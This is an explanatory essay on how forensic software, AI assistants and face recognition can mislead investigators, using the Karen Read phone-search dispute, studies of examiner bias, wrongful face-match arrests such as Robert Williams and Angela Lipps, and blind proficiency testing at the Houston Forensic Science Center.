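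Suppose the police seize a phone from Adam, the innocent man in the invented burglary. Each of these entries could be an accurate copy of the data and still mislead:

| The software reports | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| He viewed a page about window locks at 2 a.m. | He opened the browser tab at 2 a.m. and the page much later |
| A photo with the location of the burgled house | A friend took the photo and sent it to him |
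| "User searched for: window locks" | His sister searched on a tablet that shares his account |
| A picture labelled "weapon" | The picture shows a toy |

A tool's label on a picture helps investigators decide what to look at first, but a person still has to examine the picture. In a session for practitioners, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) said that AI should not drive some decisions, such as whether an image shows a child.

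The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its Horizon accounting system had recorded. *PRECEPT-4-Justice* (2021) attributes a decade of wrongful convictions to unquestioning belief in the software's output. Although Horizon was not a forensic tool, a court can believe a forensic tool's output just as unquestioningly.

### One timestamp and two accounts

Prosecutors in Massachusetts accused Karen Read of hitting her boyfriend, the police officer John O'Keefe, with her car in January 2022 and leaving him in the snow. Jennifer McCabe, a prosecution witness, was with Read when they found him. McCabe's phone contained a Google search for "hos long to die in cold". A report from Cellebrite's forensic software timestamped the search 2:27 a.m. and marked it as deleted.

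| | Defence account | Prosecution account |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of 2:27 | When McCabe searched | When McCabe opened or used the browser tab |
| Time of the search | 2:27, hours before they found O'Keefe | About 6:24, after they found him |
| Reason for the search | She already knew he was outside | Read asked her to look it up |
| "Deleted" | She was covering her tracks | She did not try to delete it |

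WBUR's *Defense highlights internet search for hypothermia in Karen Read murder trial* (2024) describes the defence's argument that the search record incriminated the witness. The prosecution argued that it showed an ordinary search in an emergency.

Ian Whiffin, an expert from Cellebrite, recreated the data on test devices. He told the court that the time showed when the tab came into focus and had nothing to do with the search, Boston 25 News reported. He also showed the jury that the time stayed the same when he made further searches in the tab. Whiffin accepted that the field's name, "last viewed time", was misleading, according to WHDH. Jessica Hyde, an examiner from another company, also put the search at 6:24.

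Cellebrite had an interest in defending its product, but other examiners can repeat Whiffin's test on a phone with the same software. That makes the test better evidence than an expert's opinion about what "last viewed" should mean. Boston 25 News reported that the defence said its expert had used five tools to reach 2:27. If all five read the same field, their agreement would confirm the number stored there but not its meaning.

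Hyde acknowledged under cross-examination that she had written in 2023 that the definitive reason for the 2:27 time was unknown. An examiner who doesn't know what a field means should say so, even if a lawyer may later use the admission against her.

The jury acquitted Read of murder in June 2025, but the verdict doesn't show which account of the search the jurors believed.

### Wrong entries and missing ones

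If Whiffin is right, anyone who took 2:27 as the time of the search made a commission error by trusting a misleading entry. An investigator could make an omission error by concluding from an empty list of messages that Adam sent none, when an update to the app may have moved them to a database the software doesn't recognise.

Software can also fail without obvious signs. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, ran 388 parsers on a public set of Android phone data. All 388 finished successfully, but 13 groups of results contained traces of program errors. An examiner who saw only the message that the job was complete would have had no reason to check those groups by hand.

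Omissions are harder for a court to correct than wrong entries, because a lawyer may never learn that something is missing from the report.

### What 53 examiners found in the same file

In the main experiment on bias in this field, Sunde and Dror (2021, *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*) gave 53 examiners the same file of data from an office computer. The examiners came from eight countries, but most were from Norway. Each worked alone on a case of leaked confidential information and had four to five hours to write a report. The researchers measured omissions by counting how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails, documents and chats, each examiner reported.

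| What the examiners read about the suspect | Traces found |
|---|---|
| She had sided with the workers in a wage dispute (weak guilt) | Most |
| She had confessed (strong guilt) | About the same as with no information |
| Nothing | More than the innocence group |
| The police thought someone had framed her (innocence) | Fewest |

None of the 11 traces was complex, but no examiner found them all. About two-thirds of the examiners found five to eight, and about a quarter four or fewer, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*.

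Examiners who had received the same information also disagreed with each other. On the researchers' measure, scores of 0.80 or more show strong agreement and scores below 0.667 are inadequate. Agreement about which traces were present was highest in the confession group, at 0.51, followed by the innocence group, at 0.44. Bastian explains in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that agreement was also low on what the traces meant and on the conclusions.

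If suspicion alone made examiners find more traces, the confession should have had a larger effect than the wage dispute. Perhaps examiners search less hard when they think a case is already solved. The wage dispute may also have suggested what to search for. All 11 traces were real, so finding more of them was not a mistake, and the innocence group's result is more worrying. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the examiners who suspected her also interpreted the traces less fairly.

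With about 13 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation. It used a single file, and the examiners knew it was an experiment and couldn't consult colleagues. In Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*, Sunde says 65 people agreed to take part, so 12 did not finish. She calls it the first study of bias in digital forensic work, and no replication appears to have been published.

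Recruiting enough examiners is a wider problem. About 102 people completed at least one of the two tasks in NIST's own test of digital examiners, which did not vary the case information. The Innocence Project's *Public Comment on NISTIR 8354 Draft* (2022) quotes NIST's acknowledgment that this was too few for meaningful conclusions.

### Why it is hard to hide the context

A laboratory can withhold a confession from a digital examiner because, as in fingerprint work, the confession isn't task-relevant. But the device also contains information that could bias her. If she reads Adam's messages to find out where he was on the night of the burglary, she may also learn that he is in debt and that his brother thinks he is a thief.

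A digital forensic examiner needs some context about the case. Sunde compares starting with too little to walking into a library without knowing what to look for. She thinks the relevance of information often has to be decided case by case, and she warns against copying safeguards from fingerprint work without testing them.

To search fairly, examiners need some information that seems biasing. If the woman in Sunde and Dror's scenario said that a colleague had used her computer, the examiner would need to know this to look for signs of a second user. In Norway, Sunde explains, the police examine devices on behalf of both sides and do not give the defence the copied data. If the police examiner doesn't check the suspect's explanation, there may be nobody else who can.

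A case manager could still reveal the information in stages. The examiner might start with a neutral question, such as which confidential documents left the company in March and from which accounts. After recording her answer, she would receive the explanations from the police and the suspect and search for evidence for and against each. Sunde says more research is needed to show that linear sequential unmasking is feasible in digital forensics and doesn't introduce other biases.

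### Testing an explanation and repeating the work

For now, Sunde puts more weight on testing rival hypotheses in a structured way. Many of the 53 examiners said they had considered different hypotheses, but the vast majority had done so only in their heads. She suggests that this doesn't prevent bias. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't assign anyone to write their hypotheses down.

Writing down the possible explanations makes it easier to see what evidence would distinguish them. If 2:27 was the time of McCabe's search, a new search in the same tab should change the recorded time. If it was when she last switched to the tab, a new search should not change it. An examiner can check this on a test phone.

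Using a second tool is a quicker but narrower check, which can reveal that the first tool translated a value wrongly. Opening the raw database shows whether both tools took the value from the same field. The examiner needs the app developers' documentation or a test like Whiffin's to learn what the developers meant by that field.

A colleague's review can catch either kind of error, but only if the colleague goes back to the data. Bauge, Ryser and colleagues, in *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics*, use a scale with seven levels:

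| Level | What the reviewer does | Could it catch a wrong entry? | Could it catch missed evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Checks that the report is complete, correctly written and clear | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 4 | Assesses the reasoning in the report | Only if the report contains a clue | Unlikely |
| 5–6 | Checks some or all of the findings with another tool or method | Yes | Seldom |
| 7 | Examines the whole case again with no prior involvement | Yes | Yes |

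A 2022–23 survey of 113 practitioners and managers in Norway and the UK found that reviews mostly stopped at level 4. Only about 10% of the UK managers and 5% of the Norwegian ones said that most or all cases reached level 5 or 6, and about a third in each country said a few cases reached level 7. Only 22 managers answered these questions, so the percentages are rough, but the practitioners' answers also suggest that few people check the data. British respondents said demand was too high for fuller reviews.

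Sunde and Dror's results suggest that a second examination could recover many of the traces the first one missed. Suppose two examiners each find six of the 11 traces. If they work independently and every trace is equally easy to find, the second will on average find 2.7 of the five that the first missed. The real gain would be smaller because both would tend to miss the harder traces. A second examiner who has read the first report will probably look in the same places, so the argument for blind verification applies here too.

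Re-examining every phone would roughly double the work. A laboratory could reserve re-examination for cases that depend on one device, and require a level 5 check of any entry that the prosecution or defence intends to rely on.

### AI assistants

In February 2025, Cellebrite (2025) announced AI features that summarise long chats and audio recordings. A newer product answers questions through a chat window. According to Computer Weekly, the company claims this product found evidence of a planned terrorist attack in three minutes, when an analyst would have needed two to three weeks. The company expects investigators to use it directly on data from seized devices instead of waiting for a laboratory. That would save time, but investigators usually know more than examiners about who is under suspicion and less about what the data fields mean.

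In a survey by Magnet Forensics, which sells digital forensic software, 68% of more than 360 private-sector specialists used AI in investigations, up from 20% in 2024, according to Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Shares The 2026 State Of Enterprise DFIR Report*.

Das and colleagues tested how far AI-written reports stay within the evidence. Three language models each wrote a report on two phones, using only records the researchers supplied. The researchers split the reports into 612 separate claims and checked each one.

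For the public Android data, all three models reported all 27 facts that the researchers considered reportable. But of 547 claims, 125 had no adequate support in the records and three contradicted them. The models' errors were mostly added interpretations rather than misreported values. One model gave a valid reference for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one, another for 145 of 189, and the third for none of 135.

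The study used the other phone to test whether the models would report findings without support, since its records supported no reportable findings under the study's rules. The models still made 48 factual claims about it, 38 of them unsupported.

These error rates are probably higher than those of the best AI models. The models tested were small or older, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and each wrote only one report per phone. The researchers also disagreed at first about 118 of the 612 claims, so deciding what counts as unsupported takes some judgment. Reports written by people can be hard to trace too. Bauge and colleagues cite an analysis of reports from 21 Norwegian criminal cases in which digital evidence could not be traced to its source.

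Khatiwala and colleagues had a language model pick out names, email addresses and other details from 2,000 database rows. It returned 42 items, of which 40 were correct. They also reported that it found 100% of the relevant evidence, but they assumed that it missed nothing and did not measure this. Their instructions asked the model to correct inconsistencies, which is risky with evidence. In the paper's example, the stored email address includes "heisenbergercarro", but the model returned it as "heisenbergcarro" with a confidence score of 10 out of 10. This could be a typing error in the paper, but in a real case an address missing two letters could belong to a different person.

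Neither study shows what an assistant would overlook on a whole phone. Das and colleagues gave their models records that people had already selected, which made omissions much less likely.

No published study appears to measure how often digital examiners accept an AI assistant's mistakes. In research on other users, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, so results from volunteers may exaggerate the risk. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which a chatbot that helped people write also shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. An examiner who edits an AI's draft might be influenced in the same way.

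*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. An examiner can read one disputed conversation and reach her own conclusion before seeing the AI's summary, but if she reads every message first, the AI saves her no time. The paper also notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A summary that links each claim to the original message should therefore be safer than one without links, if the examiner opens them.

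Links don't help the examiner find what the assistant left out. She could read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. If 1% of them were relevant, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a single conversation among 10,000 could clear Adam, the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including it. She would have to search for it deliberately, which she could do only if someone had told her his side of the story.

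## Moving from an algorithmic lead to an arrest

Many police forces tell detectives to treat a face match as an investigative lead, not as evidence of guilt. The detective is then supposed to look for evidence, but does so with a particular person already in mind.

### Tunnel vision and escalation of commitment

Tunnel vision occurs when investigators focus so closely on one suspect that they neglect other possibilities and read new evidence as fitting that suspect. Escalation of commitment means sticking to a decision because of the time, money or reputation already invested in it, even when new evidence counts against it. In the Mayfield case, agents seem to have shown tunnel vision when they explained away his lack of foreign travel instead of doubting the fingerprint match. The FBI Laboratory had also insisted that the match was right, which makes it more embarrassing to admit a mistake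 later.

Barbara O'Brien tested the effect of naming a suspect in *Prime Suspect* (2009). Participants read a mock police file, and some had to say partway through who they thought was guilty. Those who named someone were biased against that person in what they remembered, the inquiries they wanted to make and how they read ambiguous evidence. In a second experiment, asking people why their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias, but asking them to name more suspects did not.

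Ask and Granhag (2005), in *Motivational Sources of Confirmation Bias in Criminal Investigations*, compared 50 experienced investigators with 68 students. Everyone read about a murder with a prime suspect. Some learned that the suspect had a possible motive, and others that someone else might have done it. The students interpreted later evidence differently depending on which version they had read, while the investigators leaned towards the suspect's guilt in both. Experience may make people slower to accept an alternative explanation, or the investigators may have thought the one they were given was weak.

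In a later experiment with Rebelius, the same researchers found that police trainees considered evidence less reliable when it contradicted their theory of the case. The effect was stronger for witness statements than for DNA. This matters for face matches because detectives often follow them up with a witness.

All these experiments used written cases, and O'Brien's participants weren't detectives. None of the cases began with a software match, so the experiments can't show whether a computer's suggestion has more influence than a colleague's.

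### When the software and the witness make the same mistake

Suppose a camera filmed a burglar, and a neighbour saw him leave the house. Face recognition software returns Adam because he looks like the man in the video. The police put Adam's photograph in a lineup with five fillers, people they know to be innocent, and the neighbour picks him. Adam's resemblance to the burglar explains both the software's match and the neighbour's choice, so the two are not independent evidence against him, although they seem to be.

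If a false tip had led the police to Adam instead, he would probably look no more like the burglar than the fillers do, so a neighbour who picked somebody would pick him about one time in six.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger gallery makes this problem worse. The 104 participants, recruited at the University of Notre Dame, acted as witnesses. Each studied a photograph of a target, then sorted eight photographs into those of the target and those of other people, and had to get them all right before continuing. After a short break, they looked at six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the target. Each participant did this for six targets.

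Some lineups included the target. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the man whom face recognition software rated most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. Each target's five fillers stayed the same. All the photographs were of Black men, so that the galleries differed in size but not in race or sex.

| Person in the suspect's place | Chose him | Chose a filler | Chose nobody | Confidence of those who chose someone, out of 10 |
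|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

People mistakenly chose the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the others. Among people who chose someone, 32% chose the look-alike from the largest gallery, and about 20% chose the one from either smaller gallery, close to the one in six expected by chance.

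A larger gallery also makes a witness's identification of the suspect weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio of a pick falls from about 6.7 (54.9 ÷ 8.2) with the 500-image gallery to about 2.7 (54.9 ÷ 20.2) with the largest. A court that doesn't know how the police found the suspect could give the identification far too much weight.

The evidence that larger galleries make witnesses more confident is weaker. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with the 5,000-image gallery, but not significantly higher than with the 500-image one. The averages also include people who chose a filler (about two-thirds of the mistaken choices with the largest gallery), so they don't show how confident people were when they chose the look-alike.

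There is also reason for some caution about the increase in mistaken choices. It appeared only at 24,000 images, with almost no change between 500 and 5,000. The researchers tested the largest gallery in a second phase, with two new targets, but combined results from both phases for the smaller galleries. If the new targets were harder to recognise, the largest gallery would seem to cause more mistakes than it did. People also chose the unchanged fillers somewhat more often with the largest gallery, though this difference could be due to chance. That gallery supplied only six look-alikes, so one or two very convincing faces could account for much of the effect.

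Police galleries are far larger than 24,000 images, and the search in the Robert Williams case covered about 49 million. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger at that scale. That seems likely, but the experiment can't show how much stronger it would be.

### Robert Williams

Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing five watches from a shop in 2018. The city settled his lawsuit without admitting liability, so many details remain allegations.

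| Date | Decision | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2019 | A detective requested a face search using a still from the shop's video | Williams's complaint. The police chief later agreed that the image was blurry |
| 11 March 2019 | Michigan State Police named Williams as a lead, after the person running the search chose the ninth of 243 candidates | Documents from the lawsuit |
| 30 July 2019 | Detectives showed a lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the video | Police records confirm the lineup. Williams alleges that a detective had told her about the match |
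| After the lineup | A detective applied for an arrest warrant | Williams alleges that the application left out facts showing how unreliable the evidence was |

The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests. So Detroit Is Making Changes* (2024) describes the candidates. Most of the allegations come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which Williams's lawyers filed, and the allegation about the warrant comes from the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

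The lineup added almost no evidence, because the contractor had never seen the thief in person. According to the complaint, she had a still from the video beside her as she looked at the photographs. She was repeating the comparison that the software and the state police had already made, from the same poor images. Williams's lawyers say a salesperson had spoken to the thief for about 25 seconds, but the shop didn't want to force its employees to appear in court.

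Checking where Williams had been could have stopped the arrest. The New York Times reported that he was at his desk at an automotive supply company when the thief took the watches. According to WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020), his lawyer said that the police never asked Williams where he was that day.

There may also have been an earlier warning that the match was wrong. The matching photograph came from an expired driving licence, and Williams's lawyers say his newer licence photograph did not come up as a likely match. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a matched person's other photographs don't rank highly, the person being sought may not be in the gallery.

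Williams spent 30 hours in custody before his release, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

### Angela Lipps

Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo police have acknowledged some mistakes, but her lawsuit is unresolved.

The frauds took place in April and May 2025. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo had a similar case and ran photographs from the suspects' fake IDs through their face recognition software, which led them to Lipps. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said at a press conference that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched the surveillance images of the woman at the bank (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He also pointed out that someone who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. So even a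 correct match to the photograph would not have shown who committed the fraud.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The detective already had her name when making this second judgment about resemblance. Lipps alleges that she differed from the woman in the video in build, facial features and tattoos.

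West Fargo's police had the same lead in their own case but didn't ask prosecutors to charge anyone, because they lacked evidence. Fargo's police submitted their case to the prosecutor, and a judge issued a warrant.

Police in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She remained in jail there for several months while the authorities dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the face match alone doesn't explain her whole detention. She arrived at the jail in Fargo on 30 October, but the city's police say they didn't know she was there until 5 December. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), her lawyer sent evidence of an alibi on 12 December, detectives interviewed her on the 19th, and the prosecutor, judge and detective agreed on the 23rd to dismiss the charges. She left jail the next day.

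Lipps's alibi was bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Looking for such records before requesting the warrant could have prevented the arrest. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that the police also had the offender's fingerprints and DNA. If so, an examiner could have compared them with Lipps's without relying on anyone's judgment of whether her face matched.

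Zibolski at first defended the investigation, citing "a number of checks and balances". In March 2026, a week later and eight months after the arrest, he said he had just learned that nobody had submitted the surveillance images for a search. Someone who still believed in the match had little reason to check where it came from. Zibolski, however, attributed the errors to a possible lack of knowledge or an oversight, and said he had found no sign of malice.

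Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026, alleging false arrest and malicious prosecution. She does not accuse the detective of running the face search himself. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### How many arrests, and out of how many searches

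As of June 2024, The New York Times knew of seven wrongful arrests that followed face searches, three of them by Detroit's police. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. These are minimum figures, because an innocent person who pleads guilty, or whose lawyer never learns about the search, would not appear in them.

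To turn the count into an error rate, we would need to know how many searches the police ran and how many led to arrests. Few departments track their searches. Detroit does, and it averaged more than 100 a year, about half of which produced a possible match. Over six years, that would be at least 600 searches and about 300 leads. Detroit's three known wrongful arrests would be about one for every 100 leads. The share of arrests that were wrong would be higher, because not every lead ends in an arrest. This is a rough estimate for one city, whose record may have been unusually bad or unusually well documented.

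Detroit records whether a search produced a lead but not whether the lead was right. Its settlement with Williams required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face matches from 2017 to August 2023. That audit could give a better figure for how often leads are right.

Police defend the technology as a way to solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. Detroit's chief, James White, said it had helped in "getting 16 murderers off the street", but his department gave The New York Times no details of those cases. It did show the newspaper a video of a man setting fire to a gas station. Police said they had identified him by face recognition and arrested him that night, and he later pleaded guilty. The tool can help catch real offenders, but without a count of how many leads proved right, nobody can weigh that benefit against the harm.

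White blamed the wrongful arrests on officers who relied too heavily on the leads. A Florida sheriff's office made a similar argument about the arrest of Robert Dillon, who was accused of trying to lure a child in a city more than 300 miles from his home. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), Dillon alleges that the software reported "a 93% match". The sheriff's office, which runs the system, replied that its training describes the technology as only an investigative tool and that any officer who arrested someone solely because of a search result was responsible. That may be right about legal liability, but if several departments have made the same mistake, it makes little sense to rely on each detective to avoid it.

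### Why "lead only" policies fail

Detroit police arrested Williams even though the report that gave detectives his name warned, in capital letters, that it was an investigative lead only and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* describes the warning, based on police records.

A warning like this calls for more evidence but leaves detectives to decide what counts. A detective can compare two photographs, decide that the software is right, and sincerely believe that this corroborates the match. A lineup can seem even more convincing because the identification comes from someone outside the police.

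Detroit's new rules are more specific. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the settlement and the revised police manual. An arrest now requires "additional independent reliable evidence", and a face match plus a lineup identification is not enough. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Detectives can't hold a lineup based on a face match alone. The witness must have seen the crime and must not hear about the match. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's, and the lineup can't include the photograph from the face search. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

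Fargo's temporary order banned detectives from using other police departments' face recognition and required them to send requests through state or federal intelligence centres. According to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), Zibolski also expected supervisors to suggest further steps before a case reached the prosecutor. The supervisors' input seems more useful than the change in who runs the search, since an intelligence centre can also return a look-alike.

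### Evidence before a lineup

Argueta and colleagues quote a 2020 recommendation by Wells and colleagues that police should have "evidence-based grounds to suspect" someone before putting that person in a lineup. The reason is that even a fairly good witness will mostly identify innocent people if most of the suspects in lineups are innocent.

The Notre Dame results for the largest gallery illustrate this. Suppose witnesses pick 55% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent look-alikes. If half the suspects in lineups are guilty, about 27% of the suspects they pick will be innocent. If only 10% are guilty, about 77% of those picked will be innocent.

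Indiana has made a version of this recommendation law. Since 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think that such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. But the law will have little effect if a detective's own comparison of the photographs counts as other evidence. Detroit's head of crime intelligence informatics interpreted his city's rule more strictly, saying that police would need something like phone location or DNA evidence.

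A restriction on lineups also can't protect someone who is arrested without one. The published accounts of the Lipps case don't mention a lineup, so a rule about arrests might have protected her instead.

### The Osorio ruling

In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The case concerned Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was jailed in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank.

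The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit continue but doesn't find the detective liable. The judge refused for now to grant him qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. The detective denies wrongdoing. Osorio says Florence police policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads, so this may be another case where such a policy failed.

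Meredith also saw good reason to believe the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who reads only that the police have identified a suspect can't tell that software made the first selection.

The decision doesn't settle what happens when police add a lineup. Detroit police charged Porcha Woodruff with carjacking after a face search led to her photograph and the victim picked her from a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim's description of the offender had not mentioned a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. In *Woodruff v. Oliver*, the ACLU argues that a look-alike found by software will stand out among fillers who resemble the offender less. The court nevertheless ruled against Woodruff in her lawsuit in August 2025. A ban on arrests based only on a match would not clearly have helped her, because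 the police also had the victim's choice.

### A checklist for independent corroboration

Before counting evidence as corroboration, a detective can ask whether an innocent look-alike would probably produce the same result. If so, the evidence adds little to the match. This test rules out a colleague's view that the faces look alike, a second search with the same image, and the opinion of someone who has only watched the video. A criminal record doesn't help either if the gallery consists of arrest photographs, since everyone in it has been arrested.

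1. Check where the suspect was. Look for phone location data, bank transactions or work records before requesting a warrant, and follow up any alibi.
2. Compare physical traces. Have an examiner who doesn't know about the face match compare any fingerprints or DNA the offender left.
3. Look for a connection to this crime, such as the stolen goods, a payment or contact with an accomplice.
4. Compare features that the software didn't use, such as height, build and tattoos, as they were at the time of the crime. A clear difference can rule someone out, but a common height or build is weak evidence of guilt.
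5. Leave any lineup until one of the first three checks has produced evidence against the suspect. Use a witness who saw the offender in person and hasn't heard about the match, and a recent photograph other than the one the software found.
6. Ask someone new to the case to write down why the suspect might be innocent, what evidence would show it and whether anyone has looked for it.
7. Tell the prosecutor and the judge about the search, including the quality of the probe image, the candidate's rank and which evidence doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance.

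## Testing examiners with disguised cases

In real cases, a laboratory seldom learns for certain who left a print, so it can't tell how often its examiners are right. It can measure their accuracy by giving them prints from a known source. Examiners know they are being tested in an announced proficiency test, whereas in a blind proficiency test they think they are doing real work.

### Problems with announced tests

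People take more care when they know someone is testing them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a study of clinical laboratories by the US Centers for Disease Control. Most laboratories had perfect scores on announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the samples looked like ordinary work. For the announced tests, laboratories used their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample to another laboratory.

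*Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) cites two studies of drug testing from the 1970s. In both, laboratories missed more drugs in the disguised samples, but false positives rose in one and fell in the other. None of this research involved fingerprints, so it can't show how much fingerprint examiners' results would change. For automation bias, though, even a small change in behaviour matters, because an examiner who usually skips the lower candidates on a list may check them all when they know they are being tested.

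Commercial tests are also often easy. Scurich and Albright report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major provider, acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Mejia and colleagues cite research showing that the fingerprints in the company's recent tests were clearer than those in casework. If a test supplies the prints to compare without a database search, it can't reveal whether the examiner relies too much on AFIS.

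A harder announced test can still expose problems. In a 2023 test, none of the four bullets in question came from the gun under examination. One bullet was easy, and 19% of the answers on the other three were false identifications. Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match.

### How Houston disguises a case

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* explains how its quality division, which is separate from the casework sections, makes a fingerprint test case. Five staff members volunteer as donors, and their reference prints go into the local AFIS under invented names. The division presses a donor's finger onto a clean surface, sometimes twisting it, then powders the print, lifts it with tape and sticks it to a police evidence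 card. It adds an address, an offence and a sketch of the print's supposed location. The card gets a real police case number and passes through the police property room.

Several people have to know about the test. The county sheriff's office controls the local AFIS and lets the laboratory enter five invented people at a time. Police officers let their names be used on requests, and the division tells them afterwards so that they don't reveal the test if an examiner calls. The fingerprint manager usually knows too, because an examiner who gets the same invented person twice might recognise the record. Someone must also make sure that no detective or prosecutor receives the result as if it were real.

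The laboratory fingerprints all its staff, so the donors' real names are in the state and national databases. A search of those databases could therefore return a colleague's name. To avoid this, the division invents only property and other nonviolent crimes, for which examiners search just the local database.

Examiners know the programme exists. Anyone who spots a test wins a $10 coffee gift card, and anyone who wrongly reports a real case as a test pays the director $1. Examiners have to explain their suspicions, which helps the division improve its tests. After toxicologists noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat, staff started filling them in with their other hand. A fingerprint specialist caught another test because nobody would hold a crowbar where the prints were.

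From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 tests. The laboratory completed 901, and staff recognized 51 of these (5.7%) as tests.

| Work | Tests completed | Tests spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| DNA, digital, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
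| Blind verification of firearms | 40 | Not applicable |

These figures count only the tests that someone reported. An examiner with a vague suspicion might say nothing but work more carefully. In a smaller Dutch police trial, firearms examiners spotted three of 21 tests.

Supplies for the Houston programme cost about $30,000 in 2018, compared with $28,000 for the laboratory's commercial tests. Nearly all of the $30,000 went on blood samples, and the fingerprint tests cost $20. These totals leave out staff time, which is probably the larger expense. Five people worked on the programme, one of whom did most of the work, and the laboratory suggests that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Examiners also spend time on the tests, and Houston aims to keep the tests at 5% of each section's caseload.

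### What the fingerprint tests found

Houston reported that all 901 tests were satisfactory, but a fingerprint search that failed to find the donor counted as satisfactory if the donor was not on the candidate list.

Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, give a fuller account of 376 latent prints from 144 disguised cases. These are the tests in which examiners found no match for 41% of the prints although the source was in the database. They made no false identifications. The source was there for 302 of the prints, and the published percentages imply these results:

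| Outcome when the source was in the database | Prints |
|---|---|
| Source on the candidate list, and the examiner found it | 124 |
| Source on the list, but the examiner missed it | 2 |
| Searched, but the source was not on the list | 152 |
| Not searched | 24 |

Examiners recognised the source on 124 of the 126 lists that included it, or 98%. The search returned the source in only 126 of 278 attempts, or 45%. (Gardner and colleagues give 41.7%, apparently because they include the prints that nobody searched.) If the laboratory had known only that examiners missed 41% of the prints, it might have sent the examiners for retraining, although better searches would help far more.

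The software may not have caused all 152 failures, since examiners may have marked some prints badly. A colleague could check this by independently encoding the same print and searching again. If the source then appeared, the first encoding probably caused the failure.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the lack of false identifications. A second examiner checks a possible match before Houston reports it, so the result could hide the first examiner's mistakes. The test prints also seem to have been better than those in casework. Examiners considered 92% of them good enough for AFIS, compared with 44.8% of the prints in the laboratory's 2018 cases, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (2020).

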